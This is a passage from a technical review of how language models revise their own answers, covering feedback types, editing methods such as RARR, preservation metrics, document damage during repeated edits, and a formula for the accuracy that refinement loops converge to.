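Two weaker models gained more on the exam. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 16.5% to 23.5%. Flash Lite lost more than half of its correct answers, but its score still rose because five-sixths of its first answers were wrong. A model that starts with so few correct answers can gain by changing its answers fairly freely, whether or not it can tell which ones are wrong.

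Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found a similar mixture across 29 open models. Revision raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 25.5 points but made 19.1% of its correct answers wrong. Together, these figures imply that at most 63% of its first answers were correct, so the drafts were fairly weak. Changing the wording of the revision request also shifted the balance between errors corrected and errors introduced.

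*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) gives the most favourable assessment, concluding that modern models are increasingly capable of genuine self-correction. It tested models on commonsense questions, mathematics and code, and reports steady improvement from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The same model did not improve on a benchmark that adds essays and law questions.

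*RefineBench*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), is a benchmark of 1,000 problems in 11 fields, about a third of them in mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. The study tested 34 models, which had up to five turns per problem, including the first answer, and GPT-4.1 marked the results. When models critiqued their own answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 31.3%, the highest final score of any model. GPT-5 rose from 27.5% to 29.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 8.1% to 7.9%.

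In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points from self-critique and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, an exception that the averages don't show. Both models gained little in mathematics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, so the difference isn't simply due to legal essays being easier to check.

### Feedback that lists the marking criteria

Lee and colleagues also ran the loop with feedback that listed the criteria the previous answer had failed. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 81.7% after one revision and reached 98.4% by the fifth turn. Without the list, it ended at 20.8%.

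Part of this large difference comes from the score, which counts an answer only if it meets every criterion on its checklist. If a model meets each of ten criteria independently with probability 0.9, it meets all ten with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If it meets each with probability 0.99, it meets all ten about 90% of the time. A modest improvement on individual criteria can therefore raise the score a lot, while a small improvement from self-critique can leave it almost unchanged.

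The feedback also reveals the checklist used for marking. In most cases, Lee and colleagues had language models draft the checklist from a reference answer and then reviewed it themselves, so a criterion can contain part of the answer. For example, the criterion "Does the text give 1911 as the year of the chemistry prize?" would reveal the year.

In another test, they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without marking which criteria its answer had failed. This helps separate the effect of seeing the criteria from the effect of being told which ones the answer failed.

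| What Gemini 2.5 Pro received | Score at the fifth turn |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 31.3% |
| The whole checklist | 75.8% |
| The criteria it had failed | 94.7% |

The checklist alone accounts for 44.5 of the 63.4 points between the first row and the last. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can revise but can't identify what to fix. Another explanation is that the model lacked information about what the examiners wanted, in which case a fuller first prompt would also have helped. Huang and colleagues raised the same objection to Self-Refine. The remaining 18.9 points are better evidence that feedback about errors helps, since both versions of the prompt described what a good answer contains.

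When Lee and colleagues revealed only half of each checklist, the models met those criteria but still struggled with the rest. A reviser told about one wrong date will probably not find a second one by itself.

Good feedback isn't always enough. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1% after four rounds in which it was told which criteria it had failed. Kamoi and colleagues claim that the bottleneck is producing feedback. That seems right for strong models, but a small model can also fail to follow the feedback it gets.

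### Advice on where to look

A reviser with a search engine doesn't need the evaluator to supply the correct fact. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, tested whether advice on how to research is enough. They used 50 tasks from DRACO, a set of difficult research questions with marking criteria written by experts. Agents built on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched the web and wrote a cited report for each task, and GPT-5.2 marked the reports.

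The agents then revised their first reports in two separate ways. In one, the only feedback was "Please reflect on your current report and revise it." In the other, they received advice about gaps in their research.

GPT-4.1 received the criteria the report had met and missed, with the marker's explanations, and tried to infer what had gone wrong in the research. For example, if a report met the broad criteria about a law but missed the detailed ones, the agent had probably relied on summaries. GPT-4.1 then wrote advice on two or three themes, under instructions not to give figures, name papers or legal provisions, or reveal the correct answer.

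The table gives the scores for factual accuracy, one of four qualities that DRACO measures. Only the last column includes a second round of advice.

| Model | First report | After "reflect and revise" | After one round of advice | After two rounds of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.2 | 40.0 (+2.7) | 50.7 (+13.5) | 52.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.1 | 43.6 (+0.5) | 53.8 (+10.7) | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 54.2 (−2.3) | 64.5 (+8.0) | 69.2 |

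The reflecting agents could search again, and they did. When reflecting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from an average of 23 searches per report to 32, and its reports grew from about 5,800 words to 8,200, but its factual score fell. With the advice, it also made about 32 searches but opened many more pages, and its score rose by 8 points. The reflecting agents seem to have lacked guidance on where to look.

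Advice worked mainly by helping the agents find what they had missed. After reflection, GPT-4.1's reports met 72 factual criteria they had previously failed and failed 63 they had previously met. After advice, they met 185 they had previously failed and failed 81 they had previously met.

One task was to review research on detecting deepfakes, including the laws that regulate them. The first report described the laws in general terms. The advice was to find the primary legal texts and work from their specific provisions. In the revision, the agent gave the EU AI Act's formal identifier, the duties under its Article 50 and the compliance date. The report's overall score rose from 50 to 79.

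Another task asked for an analysis of the finances of CME Group, which runs futures exchanges. The advice to use quarterly filings was sound, and the agent recovered one of the missing cash-flow figures. But advice about where to look doesn't help if the agent can't find or read the page. The agent didn't find the figure for the first quarter of 2025, so the calculations that depended on it failed too. The revision also lost some correct figures, and the overall score dropped from 14.0 to 10.1.

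The study's gains are limited evidence of better factual accuracy because DRACO's score is closer to recall than to factual precision, and because the revised reports were longer. DRACO's factual criteria mostly list facts that a good report should contain, along with some errors it should avoid, so a false statement that no criterion mentions does not lower the score.

The advice also came from the rubric that scored the reports. The ban on revealing answers kept out the facts, but a suggestion to give exact legal identifiers is a strong hint about what earns marks. Sabharwal and colleagues did not test an adviser that saw the report but not the marks. An evaluator in ordinary use would not see marks either, and its advice would probably be less useful.

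The second round of advice changed the factual scores by +1.5, −4.4 and +4.7 points. GPT-4.1 met 115 factual criteria it had previously missed but lost 140 it had previously met, because it rewrote most of the report each time. For the two GPT models, the second round mainly helped reports that still had low overall scores. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, since a report that scored well through luck will tend to score worse on the next attempt.

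### From "wrong" to the right answer

*RefineBench* and the DRACO study took their feedback from the marking scheme. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) avoided this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by inserting errors and varying how much the reviser learned about them.

The experiment started with answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, mainly about programming and mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash made four damaged versions of each answer by swapping a cause with its effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. It also wrote three replies in the style of an impatient user. For a replaced fact, these could be "Nope", a doubt about that fact, or the correct fact.

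Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the damaged answers. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the correct fix and judged whether each revision contained it.

| What the reviser received | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

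The middle rows come from a smaller sample, 400 answers each against 2,000, so the steps between rows are approximate, but both models improved with every addition to the feedback. Qwen3-8B improved most when the feedback went from identifying the problem to giving the solution, as one would expect of a model that often can't produce the right answer itself. Among replaced names and numbers, the errors most like the wrong year in the Curie draft, it fixed 47.4% without feedback and 83.1% with the correction.

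The 86.3% in the first row, for revision without any feedback, comes from Gemini 3 Flash correcting errors it had planted itself, so it already had the knowledge to recognise them. A model that wrongly believes Curie won the chemistry prize in 1910 lacks that knowledge and is much less likely to correct the date without feedback.

Feedback made more difference to Gemini in real conversations, where users had complained about answers from various chatbots. Gemini resolved 89% of the problems when given the complaint and 70% without it, while Qwen3-8B resolved 53% with it and 26% without it. These figures are less reliable because the judge could only assess whether the revision did what the user asked, and its verdicts agreed poorly with human annotators'. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

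Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a judge can miss the benefit of feedback it doesn't see. They took 205 planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only when given feedback, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether the revision made with feedback or the one made without it was better. It chose the corrected revision in 54.6% of cases. On 215 such cases from real conversations, it did so in only 34%, and usually preferred the revision that hadn't addressed the complaint.

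One study suggests that models struggle to judge the same errors they struggle to fix. In its test, Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only one had fixed the error. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error without help, and in 72.2% where it had needed feedback. Good feedback can therefore look worthless when the model scoring the revisions struggles with the same errors as the model writing them.

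All the feedback on planted errors was true, which is a generous assumption because real evaluators also flag correct claims as wrong. A reviser that accepts every flag would damage those claims.

### Giving the reviser the source

Showing the reviser the source is the most direct way to bring in new information. *Design Loops, Not Prompts* (Marin, 2026) compared this with self-critique on 120 factual questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered from memory, and GPT-5.5 graded the final answers against the same standard in every condition.

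| Condition | Answers with invented content | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from memory | 40.0% | 31.7–48.9% |
| Self-critique, up to three rounds | 43.3% | 34.8–52.3% |
| Check against the source, up to three rounds | 19.2% | 13.1–27.1% |
| Source supplied from the start | 5.8% | 2.9–11.6% |

Self-critique made no detectable difference, though the model was a strong one from 2026. Checking the text against the source cut the error rate by about half in a similar number of rounds.

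The check uses no language model to judge the answer. A small program turns the question, the answer and the source into vectors, long lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and measures the angles between them. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), an earlier paper by Marin, defines one of its two scores as

$$\text{SGI} = \frac{\text{angle between answer and question}}{\text{angle between answer and source}}$$

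A score above 1 means the answer lies closer to the source than to the question. The other score compares the direction from question to answer with the average direction in examples known to follow their sources. On 300 test answers, the two scores together ranked a faithful answer above an invented one about 95% of the time.

When the check flagged an answer, the loop gave Claude the source and asked for a rewrite. Only this loop gave Claude the correct information, so the result doesn't show that measuring angles finds errors better than self-critique does. Marin acknowledges this and says the difference was deliberate. He also reports that an early run with a different model and set-up did not produce the same gain.

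An answer that passed the check never reached the source, which probably explains most of the gap between 19.2% and 5.8%. The Curie draft shows how a wrong answer could pass. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910" means almost the same as a source that gives 1911, so the two would lie very close together. An evaluator that compares the dates would catch the error.

The last row of the table supports Kamoi and colleagues' objection. If the right source is known beforehand, the writer should have it before drafting, rather than use it later to correct a draft written from memory. Feedback is more useful when the draft shows what to look up. Someone writing a short biography of Marie Curie would collect the dates of her prizes anyway, but would have little reason to search for her opinion of public ceremonies until a draft mentioned it.

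## How the reviser changes the text and what it damages

The table lists the reviser's options for each flagged claim in the Curie draft. The draft gives the wrong year for the chemistry prize, and its sentence about ceremonies is unverified.

| Action | Change to the Curie draft | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "1910" becomes "1911" | The evidence gives the right answer |
| Delete | The sentence about ceremonies goes | No source supports the claim |
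| Hedge | "She is said to have disliked public ceremonies" | The support is weak or second-hand |
| Add a source | The sentence stays and cites a letter or memoir | A further search finds support |
| Leave alone | "1867" stays | The evaluator flagged a correct claim |

Correcting the year raises the draft's factual precision from 3/5 to 4/5. Deleting the sentence about ceremonies instead raises it to 3/4, even if Curie did dislike them. Hedging that sentence may not change the score, because "is said to have disliked" still needs a source in which someone says so.

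To correct a wrong year in a three-sentence passage, the reviser can change one digit or rewrite all three sentences. If it rewrites them, it has to reproduce every correct claim, and it can lose or alter any of them.

### One question at a time: RARR

Gao and colleagues designed RARR to change as little as possible. It uses PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, and works in four steps:

1. **Questions.** PaLM reads the passage and writes questions about everything in it that needs checking, such as "When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" It does this three times, and RARR pools the questions.
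2. **Evidence.** RARR searches Google for each question, takes five pages, cuts them into passages of four sentences and keeps the most relevant passage.
3. **Agreement check.** PaLM states the answer that the draft implies and the answer that the evidence implies, then judges whether they agree. Here the answers are 1910 and 1911, so they don't.
4. **Edit.** If the answers disagree, PaLM identifies the words that need changing and then writes a new version of the passage. If they agree, the passage stays as it is.

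RARR then repeats the last two steps for the next question, using the passage as edited so far. PaLM occasionally rewrites far too much in the fourth step, so RARR rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the text.

The questions help RARR find evidence against the draft. One draft stated that California produces the most peaches. When Gao and colleagues searched for that sentence, they found an article that repeated the claim. Searching for the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article, which reported that South Carolina had overtaken California.

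The agreement check stops RARR from editing a draft when the evidence is new but doesn't contradict it. Without the check, RARR changed a sentence about how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef, replacing "ocean currents" with "ballast water". The evidence didn't contradict the draft and only described ballast water as a common route for invasive species in general.

Even with the check, irrelevant evidence can lead the reviser to make a correct claim false. RARR replaced NBC with MeTV as the original broadcaster of a 1980s television series because it had found a page advertising reruns.

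A small edit can also leave the text inconsistent. RARR edited a passage which reasoned that Homer Simpson needs only one hand to count to five because he has five fingers on each hand. It corrected the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion. Similarly, if the Curie draft described the chemistry prize as coming "seven years later" than the physics prize, changing 1910 to 1911 would make that phrase wrong.

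RARR also tends to keep claims it finds no support for. It would probably correct Curie's prize year and leave the sentence about ceremonies in place.

### Measuring how much of the draft survives

Gao and colleagues measure preservation with the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the revision:

$$\text{preservation} = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the draft}},\ 0\right)$$

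The Curie draft has 163 characters, including spaces.

| Edit | Edit distance | Preservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 becomes 1911 (a correction) | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1867 becomes 1868 (a new error) | 1 | 0.99 |
| The sentence about ceremonies goes | 32 | 0.80 |

The correction and the new error get the same score, so preservation is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy. Gao and colleagues pair it with attribution, which they define as the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports. They also ask people whether the revision keeps the draft's original intent, and set preservation to zero if it doesn't. The final score is the harmonic mean of attribution $A$ and preservation $P$:

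$$F_{1}^{AP} = \frac{2AP}{A + P}$$

An editor that replaced the whole draft with a web page would get a full attribution score, because the page supports its own text, but its preservation and final scores would be close to zero.

The table compares RARR with two earlier editors on PaLM's answers to factual questions. EFEC is a small model trained to correct single sentences using Wikipedia, and LaMDA is a Google dialogue model that searches and then rewrites its answer. People judged attribution and intent. All figures are percentages.

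| Editor | Attribution before and after | Revisions that kept the intent | Preservation | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 57.0 |

EFEC raised attribution the most, but often by shrinking the passage to a single sentence. RARR kept far more of the text, but more than half of its sentences still lacked full support from the evidence. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the answers by hand until the evidence supported everything, they preserved 88% of the text, so making these answers accurate didn't require large changes.

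Editing doesn't need a large model either. For *PURR*, Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 summarise web pages and then plant errors in the summaries. They trained a small model on about 6,000 pairs of original and corrupted summaries to restore the original text from the evidence. On the same kind of factual answers, PURR raised an automatic attribution score from 44.8% to 59.8%, while RARR reached 53.8%. PURR also preserved slightly more of the text than RARR and took about 2 seconds per passage, compared with RARR's 40.

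The same study examined 20 passages that still had low attribution after PURR's edits. In 16 of them, the questions did not cover the whole passage or the search did not find the best evidence. The editor caused the problem in one. For passages this short, finding the right evidence seems to have been harder than making the edit.

### Rejecting edits that change too much

*MEDICO* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) made preservation a condition for accepting revisions. Its reviser identifies the faulty words and replaces them. The evaluator must then approve the facts, and preservation must be above a threshold that the user sets. Otherwise the reviser tries again, up to five times.

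In one example, the draft gave the wrong name for an actress in the film *Gran Torino*. The evaluator approved the first revision because it corrected the name, but the preservation test rejected it because it added that she was an American actress. The third revision corrected the name without the addition and passed both tests.

The evaluator approved 97% to 98% of initially wrong answers after up to five rounds with combined evidence from several sources. That figure is hard to interpret because the same evaluator guided the revisions. The experiment also left out answers that were initially correct, so it couldn't measure how many the reviser would have made wrong.

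A threshold on the whole text is also a weak safeguard for long documents. If a report has 30,000 characters and the threshold is 0.9, a revision can change 3,000 characters, enough to remove several paragraphs.

### What research agents break

Chen and colleagues tested revision of long reports with a benchmark called Mr Dre. They used 266 research questions from the datasets ResearchRubrics, Dr. Bench and ResearcherBench. Experts wrote a checklist for each question. The checklists average 13 to 26 criteria, depending on the dataset.

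Five agents wrote a report on each question and then revised it separately in response to three kinds of feedback:

- **Content feedback** asked for one point that the report had missed. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the request in the style of a user, based on a criterion that the report had failed.
- **Format feedback** asked for a change such as a glossary, more subheadings or bold type for key terms. It did not call for any change to the content.
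- **Self-reflection** only told the agent to reflect on the report and revise it.

GPT-4.1-mini also graded the reports. A criterion counts as broken if its coverage drops. In the table, the figures for requests and broken criteria are averages over the three datasets. The last column gives the change in percentage points, calculated from the published results for each dataset.

| Agent | Content requests carried out | Broken after content feedback | Broken after format feedback | Broken after self-reflection | Citation faithfulness after content feedback |
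|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% | −14.5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% | −19.5 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research (GPT-4.1-mini) | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% | −6.9 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% | No citations |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% | −4.8 |

The agents nearly always did what the user asked. But after content feedback, they also lost coverage of an average of 31% of the criteria they had previously covered, and after format feedback, 21%. Since each content request concerned only one criterion, most reports ended up covering less. DR Tulu was the only agent whose coverage held roughly steady.

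The marking seems reliable enough to support this result. Two of the researchers checked 30 apparent breaks against the reports from before and after revision, and agreed with 95.8% of the judgments.

One user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir, and the revision dropped a paragraph. In another case, the user asked for more detail about DeepSeek's R1 model. The revised report listed 20 sources, down from 34, and the citation markers disappeared from the text.

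Citation faithfulness fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of agent, dataset and feedback for which Chen and colleagues could measure it. The causes differed. OpenAI's reports contained an average of 20.6 supported claims before content feedback and about 11 afterwards. After self-reflection, LangChain's agent added 10.6 claims per report, but its sources supported only 1.7 more claims than before. Sonar left citations out of 68% of its reports after self-reflection. Many of the unsupported claims may still have been true, but readers could not use the citations to check them.

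The agents did less damage when the feedback contained more requests at once, and less after self-reflection than after a specific request. Chen and colleagues suggest that a single specific target leads to more aggressive edits, but they didn't establish the cause.

They then ran four turns, counting the first report, on 75 of the questions, with a new content request each time. Coverage improved gradually for OpenAI's agent, LangChain's agent and DR Tulu, but barely improved or fell for the other two. By the fourth turn, each agent was still losing about 20% to 30% of the criteria it had covered before. Coverage was 9% to 26% below what the agents would have reached if they had carried out every request without losing any criteria they had already covered.

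The agents had written some of the lost material in response to earlier feedback. At the second turn, Sonar's reports satisfied 90% of the requests it had received so far. At the fourth, they satisfied only 66%, although the earlier requests were still in its input. Citation faithfulness also declined over the turns for every agent that cited sources.

All five agents date from 2025, and the November 2026 version of the paper includes none from 2026. Chen and colleagues also tested o3 Deep Research, a stronger OpenAI agent, on ten questions. It broke 19.1% of covered criteria after content feedback and 8.4% after format feedback. Both rates are lower than o4-mini's, but ten questions are too few for a firm comparison.

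### Separating the reviser from the writer

Chen and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the damage. In one, they had GPT-4.1 turn the user's request into a list of specific edits and told the agent to make only those changes. In the other, they handed revision from the agent to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model that follows instructions well, and gave it access to Google Search.

The table shows the results of content feedback on the smaller set of 75 questions. Changes are in percentage points from the first report.

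| Agent and method | Broken criteria | Coverage | Citation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no fix | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| OpenAI, edit plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu, no fix | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

The separate reviser broke far fewer criteria and raised coverage for both agents, but it made citations less faithful. Citation faithfulness fell from 74.6% to about 44% for OpenAI's reports.

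In the same experiment, claim groundedness, the supported share of all claims, fell by 9.4 points with the separate reviser and by 13.9 without it. Together with the faithfulness figures, this implies that coverage, the share of claims with citations, rose from about half in the original reports to nearly two-thirds after the separate reviser's changes. The reviser probably caused the damage by attaching citations to more claims without making sure that the sources supported them. Measuring only coverage would not have revealed this problem.

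### Local edits and full rewrites

Newer models still damage documents that they edit repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of instructions, the second of which should undo the first. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order. Laban and colleagues used programs written for each kind of document to compare the original with the result, and counted any difference as damage except harmless changes in wording or order.

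| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |

A few bad edits caused most of the loss. Drops of at least ten points between one check and the next accounted for about 80% of it, while many other edits left the document almost intact. Weaker models tended to delete content, while the strongest ones tended to alter it, and an altered figure is harder to notice than a missing paragraph.

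Many of these tasks required the model to reorganise the whole document, and none involved correcting facts. Changing one year in a biography is a much smaller edit. Laban and colleagues found that local edits like this were easier than splitting, merging or sorting content, and that GPT 5.4 preserved short documents better than long ones.

File-editing tools let a model replace one phrase without regenerating the rest of the document, but all four models that Laban and colleagues tested with a basic set of tools did worse with them than without them. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 kept 68.3% of the content with the tools and 71.5% without them. Even with the tools, it wrote out files itself about as often as it used code to change them.

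*Reviser* (2026) compared the two approaches more directly by training models of 100 to 300 million parameters either to make local edits or to rewrite the input. The local editors did better at making biased wording neutral, because the rewriters changed text that they should have kept. But returning the input unchanged scored slightly higher than the local editors on this task, and far higher than the rewriters. The rewriters were better at correcting grammar. The balance could be different in larger models.

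Large models can also edit more narrowly when instructed to. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted bugs in 400 programs, so they knew the smallest change that would fix each bug. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 rewrote more code than necessary. An instruction to preserve the original code cut the average amount of unnecessary change by about a third and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points. The instruction is easy to add and would be easy to test on factual prose.

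Rewriting is most harmful when the draft is better than what the reviser would have written. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that models revising another's answer moved it closer to the answer they would have given themselves. When the task was predicting film ratings, this improved people's predictions, which were weaker than the models' own, but usually made other models' predictions worse. Similarly, a reviser that misremembers the year of Curie's chemistry prize as 1910 could replace the correct date, 1911, in a draft.

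A person who knows the correction can avoid some of these problems by editing the answer directly. In *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025), users edited the model's answer and the model continued from the edited text. On five reasoning benchmarks, this worked better than sending feedback as a message, and the model was more likely to apply the correction in later steps. That would help with the Homer Simpson error, where the conclusion depended on the corrected fact.

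### When the reviser doesn't use good feedback

The research agents carried out about nine in ten content requests, but *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion about how well models follow feedback. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models had up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained what was wrong.

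Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. They compared it with a target, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the good feedback it received. On difficult competition problems in mathematics, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below that target. On general knowledge questions from TriviaQA, o4-mini reviewed the answers that Claude still had wrong after ten attempts and attributed about 72% of them to Claude failing to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback.

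The two experiments tested different skills:

| | Mr Dre | Feedback Friction |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A long report | A short answer |
| What the feedback asks for | One missing point | The correct answer, without revealing it |
| Help available | Web search | Memory and reasoning only |
| What counts as success | The report covers the point | The answer is correct |
| Can a revision spoil correct material? | Yes | No, because correct answers are final |

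An agent that must add a missing point can look it up, but a model answering from memory may lack the fact it needs to correct an answer, even if it can recognize that the answer is wrong. Some of what Jiang, Zhang and colleagues call resistance to feedback may therefore be missing knowledge, especially on TriviaQA. The experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues supports this reading, because both revisers fixed more errors when the feedback included the correction.

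Missing knowledge doesn't explain every failed correction. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to an option after learning that it was wrong. Generating 25 answers with Llama 4 models and discarding those already rejected improved accuracy, but it still fell short of the target. The researchers found no clear link between these failures and the model's confidence or familiarity with the subject, and different models got stuck on different questions.

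The best models of 2026 follow precise feedback much more reliably. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requirements that a program can check exactly, such as a word count or the position of a word. The program reported every remaining violation, and each model could revise its text up to eight times.

| Model | Texts that met every requirement |
|---|---|
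| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B beat a Qwen model four times as large, so size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. The quality of the first draft doesn't explain them either, because when Llama and three other small models revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often. Failing models often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

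In one of the tasks, the model had to reach an exact word count while keeping a list of specified words and phrases, and the feedback reported any that were missing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both succeeded at least 99% of the time. This task differs from correcting facts, but factual revision also requires the model to keep some content while changing the rest. The content requests in Mr Dre named one thing to add and didn't list what to keep. A factual refinement loop could supply such a list, because the evaluator has already identified which claims the evidence supports.

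## How many rounds to run and when to stop

Running a loop for longer gives the reviser more chances to fix errors, but also to spoil correct claims. The fix rate and the break rate determine whether accuracy rises or falls and how high it can get.

### Where repeated rounds lead

Let $a$ be the share of claims that are correct, $c$ the fix rate and $b$ the break rate. After one round the share is

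$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)c$$

The first term is the correct claims that survive, and the second is the wrong claims that the reviser puts right. The earlier condition for a helpful round, $c(1-a) > ba$, is the same as saying that $a$ is below $c/(b+c)$. If the rates stay constant, the text approaches that value however good or bad the first draft was:

$$a_t = a^* - (1-b-c)^t\,(a^* - a_0), \qquad a^* = \frac{c}{b+c}$$

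Here $a_0$ is the first draft's share and $a_t$ is the share after $t$ rounds. Each round closes a fraction $b+c$ of the remaining distance to the limit $a^*$.

Both rates depend on the evaluator as well as the reviser. To be fixed, an error has to be flagged and then repaired, so

$$c = \text{evaluator recall} \times \text{repair success}$$

A correct claim can suffer in two ways. The evaluator may flag it by mistake and the reviser then spoil it, or the reviser may spoil it while editing something nearby:

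$$b = \text{false alarms} \times \text{damage} + (1 - \text{false alarms}) \times \text{harm to unflagged claims}$$

The table gives invented values for two loops. The first evaluator's recall and false-alarm rate are close to DeepFact-Eval's.

| | Good evaluator | Weak evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator recall | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Repair success | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| **Fix rate $c$** | **0.56** | **0.10** |
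| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Damage to wrongly flagged claims | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Harm to unflagged claims | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| **Break rate $b$** | **0.05** | **0.075** |

With these rates, three drafts develop as follows.

| Evaluator | First draft | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80 | 0.872 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Good | 0.95 | 0.931 | 0.923 | 0.920 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
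| Weak | 0.80 | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.700 | 0.659 | 0.571 |

The same loop improves the 0.80 draft and makes the 0.95 draft worse. Most of the gain in the first row comes early, with 7.2 points in the first round, 2.8 in the second and 1.1 in the third.

Lowering the break rate often helps more than raising the fix rate. Halving the good loop's break rate to 0.025 would lift its limit from 0.918 to 0.957, while raising its fix rate from 0.56 to 0.80 would lift it only to 0.941.

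The formula assumes that the rates stay constant and that the reviser neither adds nor drops claims. Deletion breaks the second assumption. If the reviser deleted everything the good evaluator flagged in a 100-claim draft at 0.80, 72 correct and 4 wrong claims would remain. Precision would be 0.95, higher than any number of corrections could achieve, but the text would lose eight true claims.

### Measured rates

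In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula and tested it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight sets of short tasks. They measured the rates in one round of self-correction, in which the model was only asked the question again, and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the measured accuracy. When they changed the accuracy of the first answers, accuracy still converged to the same value.

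They call the limit an upper bound, but it is one only for a draft that starts below it. Zhang's counts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, include a model that started above its limit. The table also includes two methods for correcting mathematics answers. *BiVerify* (2026) compared these methods, its own and the older ProgCo, on the same first answers. The limits are calculated from the published counts.

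| Model or method | Correct at first | Fix rate | Break rate | Limit | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | +1.7 |
| ProgCo, mathematics | 45.6% | 9.4% | 3.7% | 71.9% | +3.4 |
| BiVerify, mathematics | 45.6% | 40.3% | 4.1% | 90.9% | +20.1 |

Llama corrected a larger share of its wrong answers than Olmo did, but its accuracy fell because it also changed nearly four times as large a share of its correct answers to wrong ones. In Zhang's tests of open models, one revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

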